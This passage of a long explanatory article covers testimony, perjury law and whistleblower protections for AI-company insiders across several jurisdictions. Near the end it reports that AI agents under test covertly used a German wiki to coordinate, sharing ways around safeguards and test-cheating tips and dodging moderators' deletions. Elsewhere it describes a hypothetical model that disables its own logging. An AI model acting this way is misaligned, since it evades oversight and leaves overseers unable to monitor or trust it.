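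OpenAI disclosed Altman's stake on its website in the summer of 2023, within weeks of the hearing, although Tech Brew's report that he "admitted" it at the trial makes it sound like news. The company wrote that Altman held no equity directly and that his only interest was through a Y Combinator fund, which had made a small investment before he worked at OpenAI full-time. This disclosure makes it hard to argue that he was keeping the stake secret, but it also shows that he could have given a complete answer at the hearing by adding one sentence.

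Molo's question was fair as impeachment. A senator who heard "no equity" would reasonably conclude that Altman wouldn't gain if OpenAI became more valuable, but he would gain at least a little. The answer also made him sound more disinterested than he was when he was advising Congress on how to regulate his own industry. The old limit on unsworn statements didn't prevent Molo from using the answer, because Altman had spoken under oath and was a defendant. The hearsay rule also restricts only statements that a lawyer offers as true, and Molo wanted the jury to think this one was false.

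According to Tech Brew, allegations from the trial prompted an investigation by the House Oversight Committee, and Republican attorneys general called on the SEC to review Altman's investments. Neither action is expressly about the answer he gave Kennedy. Altman's lawyers filed a brief accusing Molo of making "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations" during the cross-examination.

### Musk and the price of Tesla

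Musk has also had to answer for his own earlier statements. In August 2018 he wrote on Twitter that he was considering taking Tesla private at $420 a share and had secured the funding. No deal followed, and the SEC sued him in September. According to its complaint, Musk told the agency that a standard 20% premium on Tesla's share price came to $419. He said he rounded this up to $420 because of the number's association with marijuana, which he thought his girlfriend would find funny.

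Tesla shareholders also sued, and in January 2023 Musk testified before a jury in San Francisco. The shareholders' lawyer, Nicholas Porritt, asked Musk whether he had rounded the price up as a joke for his girlfriend. Musk said no and told the jury that the number was a coincidence and represented a 20% premium.

The two accounts agree on $419 of the $420 and conflict only over the last dollar, which made no difference to whether Musk had secured the funding. But the contradiction was useful to Porritt because it suggested that Musk had been careless with an announcement that moved the share price of a huge company, and that he was now making his reasons sound better. The jury found in Musk's favour anyway. A contradiction that makes headlines may have little effect on the verdict if it isn't about something the jury has to decide.

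### When a contradiction is a crime

Few contradictions amount to perjury, though lawyers sometimes warn insiders about it. Under the general federal perjury statute, a prosecutor must prove that the witness made a false statement under oath, that she didn't believe it, and that it was material, meaning it could have influenced the decision at hand. What Ruth said on the podcast can't be perjury because she wasn't under oath. Her testimony can't be perjury either if she believes the company shortened the test, even if she is wrong.

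A separate statute, 18 U.S.C. § 1001, makes it a crime to lie to the federal government about something material, whether or not the speaker is under oath. For statements to Congress, it covers only certain matters, including an "investigation or review" by a committee. The maximum sentence is normally five years in prison, the same as for perjury.

Under a third statute, 18 U.S.C. § 1623(c), a prosecutor can sometimes rely on a contradiction between two sworn statements without proving which one is false. Both statements must be material and made in federal court proceedings, and they must be so inconsistent that one of them has to be false. Suppose Ruth had said "they skipped it" in a deposition and then "they shortened it" at trial. A prosecutor could argue that one of those statements must be false. But Ruth would have a defence if she believed each statement when she made it, for example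 because she saw the test records only after her deposition. The statute doesn't cover unsworn interviews, or even every sworn statement. In *Dunn v. United States* (1979), the Supreme Court decided that an interview under oath in a lawyer's office wasn't formal enough to count.

Prosecutors also have trouble with answers that are misleading but true. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer for the creditors of a bankrupt film company asked its owner, Samuel Bronston, whether he had any Swiss bank accounts. He truthfully said no. The lawyer then asked whether he had ever had any, and Bronston replied, "The company had an account there for about six months, in Zurich." That was also true, but he had earlier had a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years. The Supreme Court unanimously threw out his perjury conviction. A witness who dodges a question doesn't commit perjury if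 his answer is literally true, because the lawyer can notice the dodge and ask again.

#### Testing the equity answer

Altman was under oath at the Senate hearing, so his answer could in principle be perjury. The contradiction statute doesn't apply because a congressional hearing isn't a court proceeding, so prosecutors would have to prove that the answer was false and that he knew it.

Whether Altman's answer was false depends on what "equity" means. Nothing in the trial reports contradicts him if it means shares or units he owned himself, but his answer was false if it includes any interest that rises in value with OpenAI. Someone with money in an index fund might truthfully say that she owns no Microsoft shares, even though the fund owns many. Altman's answer is harder to excuse because he had run Y Combinator and was much more likely to know what its fund owned. But when a word has two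 ordinary meanings, a prosecutor has to prove that the witness meant the one that makes his answer false.

*Bronston* helps Altman here, though the facts differ. Kennedy hadn't asked about equity, so Altman wasn't dodging a question. He raised the subject himself, which arguably gives him less excuse for leaving part of it out. The Court's reasoning still fits, because Kennedy or any other senator could have asked whether Altman had an interest through a fund.

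Prosecutors would also have to show that the answer was material. They could argue that senators gave his advice more weight because they believed he had no stake. His lawyers could argue that the exchange was banter about his salary and that a small holding in an old fund wouldn't have changed anyone's view. The general five-year deadline for federal charges would expire in May 2028. Nobody has charged him, and a conviction looks unlikely on the public evidence. But a juror in Oakland could accept all of this and still think he had given senators the wrong impression.

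#### Prosecutions that people fear anyway

Prosecutors sometimes bring charges even when the legal case is weak. In October 2026 the Justice Department charged two former FBI agents with making false statements to Congress about past investigations of Hunter Biden, according to WADK's *Ex-FBI agents fighting charges accusing them of lying about Hunter Biden probe*. They are fighting the charges, which they call politically motivated. An FBI agent testified that the case grew out of a speech by President Trump, and the magistrate judge said the government's behaviour was making him more concerned that their complaint had merit.

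In the same month, a grand jury refused to indict Cassidy Hutchinson, a former White House aide, for lying to the House committee that investigated the attack on the Capitol, according to WADK's *DOJ fails to get indictment against former Trump aide Cassidy Hutchinson* (2026). She had repeated a story about Trump that she said someone else had told her, and other White House employees didn't confirm a key detail. If someone did tell her the story, her testimony was true even if the story wasn't. She still faced a possible indictment. An AI researcher invited to testify before a committee might reasonably worry about that, but Hutchinson's case is a reason to fear powerful enemies more than small differences between two accounts.

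### The argument for saying nothing

When insiders explain why a pending or possible lawsuit keeps them from talking, they often compress several steps into one. Written out in full, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. I may have to testify about these events.
2. If I talk about them now, my testimony may turn out to differ from what I said.
3. If it differs, a lawyer will use the difference, and the jury will believe me less.
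4. If I say nothing, the lawyer will have nothing to use.
5. Avoiding that harm matters more than anything I could achieve by talking.
6. So I should say nothing.

Only about one federal civil case in a hundred reaches trial, though lawyers take depositions in many of the others. Some insiders are much more likely to testify than others. Toner and Murati had good reason to expect questions under oath about the week Toner helped fire Altman and Murati replaced him. An engineer who left OpenAI in 2022 and never dealt with the board has much less reason to expect to testify.

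Insiders are less likely to contradict themselves when they describe first-hand observations, because these accounts seldom change much. Toner's account of ChatGPT's launch, for example, was the same on a podcast in 2024 and in court two years later. Guesses about other people's motives, such as Ruth's "Management buried that test," are much more likely to change, because discovery may bring out emails that the speaker has never seen.

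Lawyers will use any inconsistency they find, but how much it hurts depends on who the witness is. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 10% chance that she will have to testify, and a 20% chance that, if she does, her testimony will differ embarrassingly from what she said in a careful interview. The combined risk is 2%. If it happens, she will have an unpleasant hour and the jury may give less weight to her evidence. That matters, especially if she cares about the outcome, but it won't ruin her. Altman was a defendant whose honesty was a central issue, and a contradiction could have contributed to him losing his job, so advice that is sensible for him may be much too cautious for Ruth.

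Even if Ruth has said nothing publicly, the company's lawyer will have material to use against her. She will have sent messages and attended meetings where other people took notes, and the company will have most of these records. The lawyer can also use her silence. If an earlier account leaves out something that anyone would naturally have mentioned, judges may treat the omission as an inconsistency. The lawyer can ask why, if she thought the model was dangerous, she told her exit interviewer that everything was fine, or why she told nobody for two years. An NDA would explain why she told nobody outside the company, but not why she never told her own manager.

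Whether the harm outweighs the good depends on what Ruth has to say and who needs to hear it. Her lawyer isn't well placed to judge this. Ruth may blame her lawyer for allowing an interview that hurts her in court, but nobody will blame the lawyer if she stays quiet and the public never learns something useful. So even a conscientious lawyer has some reason to recommend more silence than Ruth would choose for herself.

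Even if every premise were true of Ruth, most of the danger would come from careless statements. That is a better reason to speak carefully, or to wait a few weeks until after a deposition, than to say nothing for years. The argument for silence is strongest for someone who is a party to a lawsuit, has an uncertain memory and has little to add to what is already public.

### How an insider can speak and stay credible

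Speaking early can help a witness. In *Tome v. United States* (1995), prosecutors accused a father of abusing his young daughter. His lawyers said the girl had invented the story so that she could live with her mother. The prosecution responded by calling six witnesses who repeated what the girl had told them. The Supreme Court decided that her earlier statements couldn't be used as evidence in this way, because she had made them after the supposed reason to lie arose. If she had made them before, they would have been a good answer to the defense, because she wouldn't yet have had that reason to lie.

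Suppose Ruth tells an interviewer in January that the company shortened the test, and joins a rival AI company in June. When she testifies, her old company's lawyer suggests that she made the story up to please her new employer. The January interview can then come in as evidence that her account is true. If she had first told the story in August, that statement couldn't be used to rebut the lawyer's suggestion, because she already worked for the rival. Todor Markov would have had the same problem if he had testified for Musk. He was already at Anthropic when he signed his declaration about Altman, so he would have needed a statement he made before he moved there.

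Since 2014 the federal rule has also let a witness's earlier consistent statements count as proof when they answer other attacks, such as a claim that the witness was inconsistent or misremembered. The comment to *Ariz. R. Evid. 801*, Arizona's matching rule, explains that the timing requirement from *Tome* still applies when the witness is accused of recently making up the testimony or having a motive to lie. A lawyer can't play friendly interviews before anyone has attacked the witness, and an insider who said nothing before testifying has no earlier statement to offer.

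Wording makes a bigger difference day to day. Ruth could have said on the podcast, "When I left in March, they had cut the break-in test from ten days to two. I don't know whether they finished it." She would have given a date, separated what she saw from what she didn't know, and left herself room to learn more. A lawyer would have struggled to find a contradiction in that, though it might still have breached her NDA. If Altman had told Kennedy that he owned no shares himself but that a fund he had invested in held a small stake, Molo would have had one fewer question to ask.

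Naming the source of second-hand information also helps. Sutskever would have had less to concede under oath if his memo on Altman had said throughout which incidents he had seen and which Murati had described to him. An insider who realises she got something wrong in an interview can publish a correction. A lawyer may still quote the mistake, but the other side can then show that she corrected it before anyone had put pressure on her.

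Notes made at the time are often better than memory. If Ruth writes down the test result on the day she sees it, she can reread the note before testifying, although the other side may then be entitled to see it. If she has forgotten the details by the time of the trial, the federal rules may allow someone to read the note to the jury, provided she made it while the events were fresh in her memory and can say that it was accurate.

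Notes have their own risks, as Brockman found when the jury saw his journal. If Ruth takes home a notebook of test results, she may breach her NDA even if she shows it to no one. She would be safer leaving the results in the company's files and keeping a short private record of dates, meetings and where the documents are, so that a lawyer with a subpoena knows what to ask for.

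## When the law protects disclosure

Several laws let employees take what they know to particular people while they still work at the company, without waiting for a subpoena, and forbid the company to punish them for it. Lawyers call this a protected disclosure. Whether a disclosure is protected depends on who is speaking, what the information is about, who receives it, and what the speaker believes. It must meet a single law's requirements on all four points. An employee who reports a serious danger to the wrong person can therefore go unprotected even if the report is true. A mistaken report can qualify if the employee had good reason to believe it.

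### California's general law

Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code protects employees in almost every industry who disclose information about a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule. The employee may give the information to a government or law enforcement agency, to someone with authority over her, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. She may also testify before a public body that is holding an inquiry. She needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that the information shows a violation, so she is still protected if she makes an honest and reasonable mistake.

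CSUDH's *Whistleblower Protection Act*, a notice for state university staff, adds unsafe working conditions to the list of protected subjects, but only where they affect employees. This would cover exposed wiring in a test lab but not a chatbot that endangers customers.

The law also covers some people who haven't reported anything yet. According to CalChamber's *Whistleblower Protections*, an employer may not retaliate against an employee because it believes she may disclose information. If Ruth's manager sees the attorney general's complaint form open on her screen and fires her that afternoon, Ruth can rely on section 1102.5 even though she never sent the form.

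Her test figure is a harder case. Suppose no statute requires a model to leave its log running. If Ruth tells the attorney general only that the model switched off its log in 6 of 200 runs, she is describing a fault, not a violation. If she adds that the company promised customers the log could never be switched off, she is describing what may be false advertising, and the law probably protects her. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, California accuses the company of misleading the public about safety, so it would be hard to call an employee unreasonable for reporting similar conduct.

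However, Section 1102.5 doesn't apply when an employer acts against an employee for breaching the confidentiality of trade secrets, and the company could say it dismissed her for that reason. Her bare count of failures is probably not a trade secret, but a document explaining how the model works may well be, and an investigator might want to see such a document.

### SB 53 and catastrophic risk

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the largest AI models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It also added a whistleblower chapter to the Labor Code that protects a "covered employee", defined as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".

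Ruth tests models for safety, so she probably qualifies. A colleague in sales who sees the same results doesn't, and neither does a contractor or an employee of an outside evaluator such as METR. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to the bill narrowed this group. "Illusion" is a little strong, because section 1102.5 still protects employees outside the group who report a company for breaking SB 53. But the new law doesn't protect them if they report a danger that breaks no law.

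A covered employee can report a violation of SB 53, such as a large developer ignoring its own published framework or making a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk. The employee can also report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if it involves no violation. The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also be doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

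A covered employee may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or fix the problem. The company may not make a contract that prevents such a report, so Ruth's NDA can't lawfully stop her. SB 53's whistleblower chapter has no trade secret exception like the one in section 1102.5.

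Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. Anyone who files a report gets monthly updates on the investigation. The company's officers and directors see the reports every quarter, though anyone accused in a report doesn't see it. This channel would have been useful to Ruth, whose managers left her figure out of the safety report, and it might even have brought the figure to the board. But if only four people saw the test results, her managers will probably guess who wrote the message.

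Reports to the attorney general are exempt from California's public records law. Starting in January 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual summary that omits identifying details. So even if Ruth reports the 6 runs properly, a customer might never learn about them.

### Trade secrets and federal immunity

A section of the Defend Trade Secrets Act, 18 U.S.C. § 1833(b), gives people immunity under federal and state trade secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers secrets in court filings made under seal. Employers have to mention this immunity in their confidentiality agreements. An employer that leaves it out of an employee's agreement can't collect legal fees or the extra damages for wilful disclosure from that employee.

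The immunity lets Ruth show a lawyer the real documents before she decides what to do. It blocks trade secret claims, but its text doesn't mention breach of contract or dismissal. It also requires a suspected violation of the law, so it doesn't cover dangers that break no law.

Even someone who qualifies for the immunity may have to prove it in court. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee, Loftus, who had taken documents and given them to his lawyer. Loftus asked the judge to dismiss the case because of the immunity, but the judge refused because nothing yet established what the documents contained or whether Loftus would use them only to report a violation. Copying a few relevant pages gives an employee a much better chance of protection than copying a whole server.

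### The 2024 complaint about OpenAI

The SEC's Rule 21F-17 prohibits anyone from impeding a person's communication with the agency's staff about a possible securities violation. It expressly forbids enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement to impede such communication. A company can break the rule with the wording of a contract, even if no employee ever tried to contact the agency.

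In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had sent the SEC a letter complaining about OpenAI's employment, severance and confidentiality agreements. They alleged that the company had required staff to get its consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to give up the cash awards the SEC pays for successful tips. They also said the non-disparagement clause made no exception for reports to the SEC. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit papers.

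No SEC penalty or settlement over the complaint has become public. The SEC keeps its investigations confidential and often closes them without an announcement, so the lack of a public penalty doesn't prove that the agreements were lawful. The rule applies to privately owned companies such as OpenAI. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 over separation agreements that made departing staff give up whistleblower awards. A fine of that size would have been small for OpenAI, but JPMorgan paid $18 million the next year over agreements with its clients.

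The rule covers only securities violations. Ruth could use it to report that her company falsely told investors its logs were reliable, but not to report that the model is dangerous.

Anthropic's staff gained another protection when the company listed its shares in November 2026. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act forbids listed companies from retaliating against employees who report suspected shareholder fraud to a supervisor, a federal agency or a member of Congress. OpenAI's staff generally won't have this protection until their company lists.

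### The federal AI bill

Private-sector whistleblower law in the United States has grown industry by industry. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* traces the pattern to a 1978 law on nuclear energy. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties.

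The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill, would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a violation of federal law related to AI, a security lapse that might let someone steal a leading AI system, or a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to regulators, law enforcement, any member or committee of Congress, or people inside the company with power to act. They would need only a reasonable belief that the problem existed. Someone whose employer retaliated could get their job back with double back pay, and no contract could waive these rights or force the dispute into arbitration.

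The phrase about failing to respond could weaken the bill's protection. A long-standing law for federal employees protects reports of a substantial and specific danger regardless of what the employer did about it. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) points out that the bill would make an AI employee show both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate. The company could then point to any response, however feeble. If it answered Ruth's finding by adding a line about logging to page 40 of the user manual, her protection might depend on whether a judge considered that an appropriate response.

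Gitau and colleagues, who work for two groups that support whistleblowers and AI safety research, also worry about how much money a dismissed engineer could recover. They cite self-reported data that put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. Courts haven't settled whether back pay includes shares an employee would have earned later. If it doesn't, doubling a year's cash salary of about $280,000 would only match what the engineer would have earned in cash and equity had she kept her job. An employee on a work visa may also have to leave the country long before any court orders the company to rehire her.

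The bill went to the Senate committee that handles labour matters, and 22 groups wrote to the committee's chairman to support it (Office of Sen. Chuck Grassley, *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). It was still in committee in June 2026 (Legisletter, *S. 1792*). That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. St. George (2026) reported in September that no vote on AI regulation was expected soon (*AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs*). Congress was still working on the defence bill in early December, and it isn't clear whether the amendment will survive.

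A House discussion draft called the Great American AI Act included whistleblower protections, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In July its sponsors introduced the main part as the FRONTIER Act, which "contains not one word" of them, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a Canary Institute post. The post calls the omission odd because the bill creates a confidential way for members of the public to report incidents. Employees could use it too, but the bill wouldn't stop their company from firing them afterwards.

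The FRONTIER Act might also weaken California's protections. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says that the bill would override state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting, and names SB 53 as one of its targets. Whistleblower protection isn't on that list, so SB 53's whistleblower chapter might survive. But one of the two things the chapter lets employees report is a breach of SB 53's other rules, and the bill would override most of those.

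### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets safety duties for large AI developers but has no whistleblower section like California's. Employees there have less need of one because Section 740 of New York's Labor Law already protects current and former employees, and many independent contractors, who report a violation of law or something they reasonably believe is a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". They can report to a supervisor, a government agency or a legislator, but they must normally try to tell a supervisor before going outside the company. This does not apply if, for example, the danger is serious and imminent or they have good reason to think the company would destroy evidence.

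Illinois's new AI law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time. An employee in Chicago wouldn't have to rely on it for protection, because since 2025 the state's general Whistleblower Act has covered good-faith reports to managers or government agencies of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write that most state laws protect only reports of legal violations and name New York as the exception, but Illinois is now an exception too.

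When the two AI laws take effect, the general statutes will also protect people who report breaches of those AI laws. If a developer hides an incident that the RAISE Act requires it to report, an employee in New York can tell the state without having to argue about how dangerous the incident was.

### Britain and the European Union

British law covers a wider list of subjects. To be protected under the Employment Rights Act 1996, a worker must reasonably believe that a disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of several things, including a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to anyone's health or safety, even if the danger breaks no law. The worker can tell the employer, a lawyer or a person or body on an official list. Britain has no general AI regulator, but the list includes members of Parliament.

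Section 43G of the Act extends the protection to disclosures to other recipients, who may include a journalist or a safety group. The worker must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true and must not be acting for personal gain. She must also have a reason for going outside the company, for example that she has already told her employer or reasonably expects to suffer if she does. The disclosure itself must be reasonable in all the circumstances. A tribunal looks at who received the information, how serious the problem was, what the employer had done about it and whether the disclosure broke a promise of confidentiality to someone else, such as a customer.

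Section 43H drops the requirement to try another route first if the problem is "exceptionally serious". The other conditions remain much the same. Section 43J voids any agreement to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure. That rule would apply to DeepMind's lifetime ban on criticism.

These sections can work in practice. In 2025 an employment tribunal found that the Foreign Office had unfairly dismissed Josie Stewart, an official who gave the BBC information about Britain's chaotic withdrawal from Afghanistan, and that her disclosure was protected. But she had lost her job years earlier and could not have known how the tribunal would judge what was reasonable.

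The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields. From August 2026, the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, extends this protection to people who report breaches of its own rules. The directive covers contractors, former staff and non-executive directors, so it would protect someone in Tom's position, while the American laws generally wouldn't. A person can report inside the company or straight to a public authority. The European Commission opened a channel for AI reports in November 2025.

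The directive treats going public as a fallback. It protects people who do so if an authority received their report and didn't take appropriate action within the deadline, usually three months. It also protects them if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the public interest is in imminent or obvious danger, or that reporting to the authorities would lead to retaliation or achieve little. Unlike the British Act, the directive requires a breach of the rules, which can include conduct that defeats their purpose. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring a grave danger may itself be a breach.

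### Who may hear it

The table shows which recipients each law allows. It assumes that the speaker, the subject and the belief all qualify.

| Law | Manager | Regulator | Legislator | Outside safety group | Journalist | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California section 1102.5 | Yes | Yes | If holding an inquiry | No | No | No |
| California SB 53 | Yes | Attorney general or federal authority | Perhaps in Congress | No | No | No |
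| Federal trade secret immunity | No | Yes, in confidence | Probably, in confidence | No | No | No |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | No | SEC only | No | No | No | No |
| Sarbanes-Oxley (listed companies) | Yes | Federal agencies | Congress | No | No | No |
| New York section 740 | Yes | Yes, usually after a manager | Yes, usually after a manager | No | No | No |
| Federal AI bill (not law) | Yes | Yes | Congress | No | No | No |
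| UK Employment Rights Act | Yes | Yes, if on the list | MPs | On conditions | On conditions | On conditions |
| EU directive | Yes | Yes | No separate right | Unclear | On conditions | On conditions |

The entries for managers are "no" where they are because Ruth hardly needs immunity from trade secret law to tell her own manager a company secret, and because the SEC's rule covers only contact with the SEC. The EU entry for safety groups is unclear because a private message to one is neither a report to an authority nor a disclosure to the public.

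None of the American whistleblower laws in the table protects a warning to the press about a product, but federal labour law may still cover American employees who complain to a journalist about their working conditions.

### A danger that breaks no law

Suppose Ruth now discovers that, in long conversations, her company's chatbot sometimes tells people with chest pain to wait until morning. She estimates that this could kill about 20 people a year. Suppose also that the company doesn't sell the chatbot as a medical product and that no rule sets a standard for this kind of advice. Her manager thinks a fix can wait until the next version.

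An insider who can't point to a violation has no protection under section 1102.5 if she takes her concern to the attorney general. SB 53 doesn't protect her either if she is warning of deaths that would happen one at a time, because its definition of catastrophic risk requires a single incident. Even 500 separate deaths wouldn't meet it. The federal immunity requires a suspected violation, and the SEC's rule requires a possible securities violation.

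A lawyer would probably ask Ruth what the company has told its customers. If its website says that doctors have checked the chatbot's medical advice, and they haven't, she can report the false claim and explain the danger when she does. In California, then, her protection may depend more on whether the company exaggerated in its marketing than on how many people might die.

If she worked at the company's New York office, she could report the danger itself. She has already told her manager, so she could go to a state agency next. The federal bill would probably protect her too, though the company would argue that fixing the problem in the next version was an appropriate response.

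In London, she could also tell an MP if the manager did nothing, and she might be able to tell a newspaper under section 43G. A tribunal would ask whether she had given the company a fair chance to fix the problem and whether she had handed over users' private conversations. She could lose the protection if the newspaper paid her. In Paris or Berlin, her case would depend on whether the AI Act's duty to reduce serious risks covers this risk, which courts have yet to decide.

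Sayidali and colleagues use OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face to make a similar point. They imagine an employee who foresaw the danger and warned a government body, and conclude that it is unclear whether current law would have protected that employee. SB 53 might have helped a covered employee who believed the agents could cause more than $1 billion in damage, but few people could have supported such an estimate before the break-in.

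### Should telling a safety group count?

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three researchers over information they had allegedly shared with an outside safety group, which made legal protection for such disclosures an urgent question. Charlie Bullock of LawAI wrote, in a post that Nolan quotes, that he knew of no law protecting them and that there "probably shouldn't be" one. He treated whether OpenAI had been fair to the researchers as a separate question, on which he was waiting for more facts.

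Bullock's post doesn't explain why the law shouldn't protect these disclosures, but some reasons are easy to see. Anyone can found a safety group, so a law that protected disclosures to all of them would let an employee give a company's secrets to a few people who may have weak computer security or ties to a competitor. Unlike officials, who can face punishment for leaking trade secrets, a private group usually has no obligation to the company unless it has signed an agreement. It also usually lacks officials' power to demand further documents and order a company to act. An employee can already report a real emergency to the attorney general.

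Congressman Greg Casar took the opposite side within days, saying that OpenAI's decision "looks like they're firing whistleblowers". His comment was more a political reaction than an argument about what the law should be. Gitau and colleagues made a more careful case in July, before the dismissals. They want the federal bill to protect disclosure to the press, researchers or the public when the proper channels have failed to act within a reasonable time, when the danger is serious and imminent, or when the employee reasonably believes that using those channels would be futile or would lead to retaliation or concealment. They would exclude classified information. Without such a rule, they argue, an employee whose report leads to no action has to keep quiet or lose all protection.

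Outside experts are also useful because an official who receives Ruth's logging figure may not know whether 6 runs in 200 is alarming or normal. METR or Redwood Research could probably tell him within an afternoon. Ruth might want to ask an expert before reporting, because she could be wrong, and a false alarm would waste an investigator's time and harm her career.

Much of that benefit is available without a general right to disclose. A regulator can hire the experts itself. Ruth can describe the problem in general terms. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, one of the groups behind Gitau's paper, runs a service that lets insiders ask experts questions anonymously without revealing confidential information. Legislators could also allow disclosure to a few named outside groups, on condition that they protect trade secrets. That would answer the objection about three people with a website, though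 companies would fight over which groups were named.

None of this answers Gitau's objection about a regulator who does nothing. Bullock's position is reasonable as long as the official channels work, but American law currently offers employees very little when they don't. The British rule seems a better compromise because it makes the employee justify going outside official channels. It might not have helped the three researchers, since nobody has shown that they were reporting a danger.

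### Why retaliation is hard to prove

Even a disclosure that meets every other legal requirement protects Ruth only if she can link it to how the company treated her afterwards. This can be difficult because companies rarely record whistleblowing as the reason for a dismissal.

A dispute at OpenAI illustrates the difficulty. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the company fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her raising concerns about child safety and objecting to the risky launch of an "adult mode" for ChatGPT, which would allow erotic conversations. OpenAI said that her departure had nothing to do with the concerns she had raised, and that it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee. She denies discriminating against anyone. Sayidali and colleagues take their account from the Wall Street Journal, and no court has publicly ruled on who is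 right.

There are at least three possible explanations. OpenAI may have invented or exaggerated the complaint to get rid of her. It may have received a genuine complaint and treated her as it would have treated anyone else. Or it may have received a genuine complaint that would normally have led to a warning, and dismissed her because she had become a nuisance. All three fit what each side has said in public, except that the last two require her to be wrong about the discrimination, or at least the company to have believed the complaint. Most of the documents that could settle the question are in OpenAI's files, and the company has a legitimate reason not to publish a colleague's complaint.

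A dismissal soon after a safety warning is suspicious, but it is weaker evidence of retaliation than it seems. Suppose a company dismisses 2% of its staff every three months for ordinary reasons. If 100 employees raise safety concerns in one quarter, about two of them will lose their jobs soon afterwards even if nobody retaliates. Each could truthfully say that the company fired her within weeks of her warning. If the company dismissed ten of the 100, ordinary turnover would be hard to accept as the explanation, but outsiders seldom have those figures.

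California law tries to make retaliation easier to prove. Since 2024, if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a disclosure protected by section 1102.5, the court presumes retaliation, and the employer must give evidence of another reason. The employee must then show that her disclosure was a contributing factor, even if there were other reasons. If she succeeds, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the disclosure. SB 53 uses the same test and lets a judge order temporary relief while the case continues. The judge must consider whether refusing relief would make other employees afraid to report.

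The OpenAI executive would probably fall within the 90 days, but the presumption helps only someone whose disclosure was protected. If she had told her managers that the product might break laws against sexual material involving children, she would have a good argument under section 1102.5. If she had said only that the launch was unwise, OpenAI could in principle have fired her for saying so. The public accounts don't report her words in enough detail to tell whether her disclosure was protected.

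Employees can also win on the law and still wait years for their case to end. UBS, the Swiss bank, dismissed a research strategist named Trevor Murray in 2012, soon after he told his supervisor that colleagues were pressing him to slant his reports. He sued under Sarbanes-Oxley, and a jury awarded him about $900,000 in 2017. An appeals court threw out the verdict because the jury hadn't been told that Murray had to prove UBS intended to retaliate. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously decided that he didn't have to prove this. The next year the appeals court found a different fault in the jury instructions and ordered a new trial, 13 years after he lost his job.

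Before anything goes wrong, Ruth can improve her chances by reporting in writing and naming the law she thinks the company is breaking. The company will then find it harder to claim it didn't know she had made a protected disclosure.

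## What silence costs the public and what it protects

If Ruth tells a newspaper about the 6 runs in 200, no American whistleblower law stops her company from firing her for it. Many people who work on AI safety think a law should, because they believe the public loses something important when people like her keep quiet.

### The accountability argument

Their reasoning usually has four premises:

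1. Insiders know things about AI companies that the public needs to know.
2. Nobody else gives the public this information in time.
3. Insiders hold it back largely because of contracts, lawsuits and the fear of dismissal.
4. Loosening those limits would do more good than harm.

Anyone who accepts all four claims should want companies to loosen the limits, or legislators to require them to. But the argument could justify loosening a lifelong ban on criticism without justifying the same for a rule against publishing the layout of a company's servers.

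The Institute for Law & AI points out that employees often see wrongdoing well before the public or the government does. But the public doesn't need to know everything that interests it. Sutskever's memo accusing Altman of lying mattered most to OpenAI's employees in November 2023, when they had to decide whether to threaten to quit over Altman's firing. OpenAI's exit agreements mattered to anyone about to take a job there or wondering why its former staff said so little.

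### The German wiki

In May and June 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing used DseWiki, a nearly dormant German programming site edited by volunteers, as a message board. *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the agents made more than 15,000 edits. They swapped methods for getting around OpenAI's safeguards and discussed Tor, software that hides where an internet user is connecting from. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they also shared tips on cheating in OpenAI's tests. When moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent worked out that they were deleting in alphabetical order and told the others to try a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ".

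Two outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, found the pages in late August while looking for unauthorised AI behaviour. OpenAI confirmed the story only after Reuters published it on 4 September. The moderators had noticed the pages much earlier. Some agents had signed themselves "OpenAIResearcher", but the moderators presumably didn't know that a company's tests had produced the pages.

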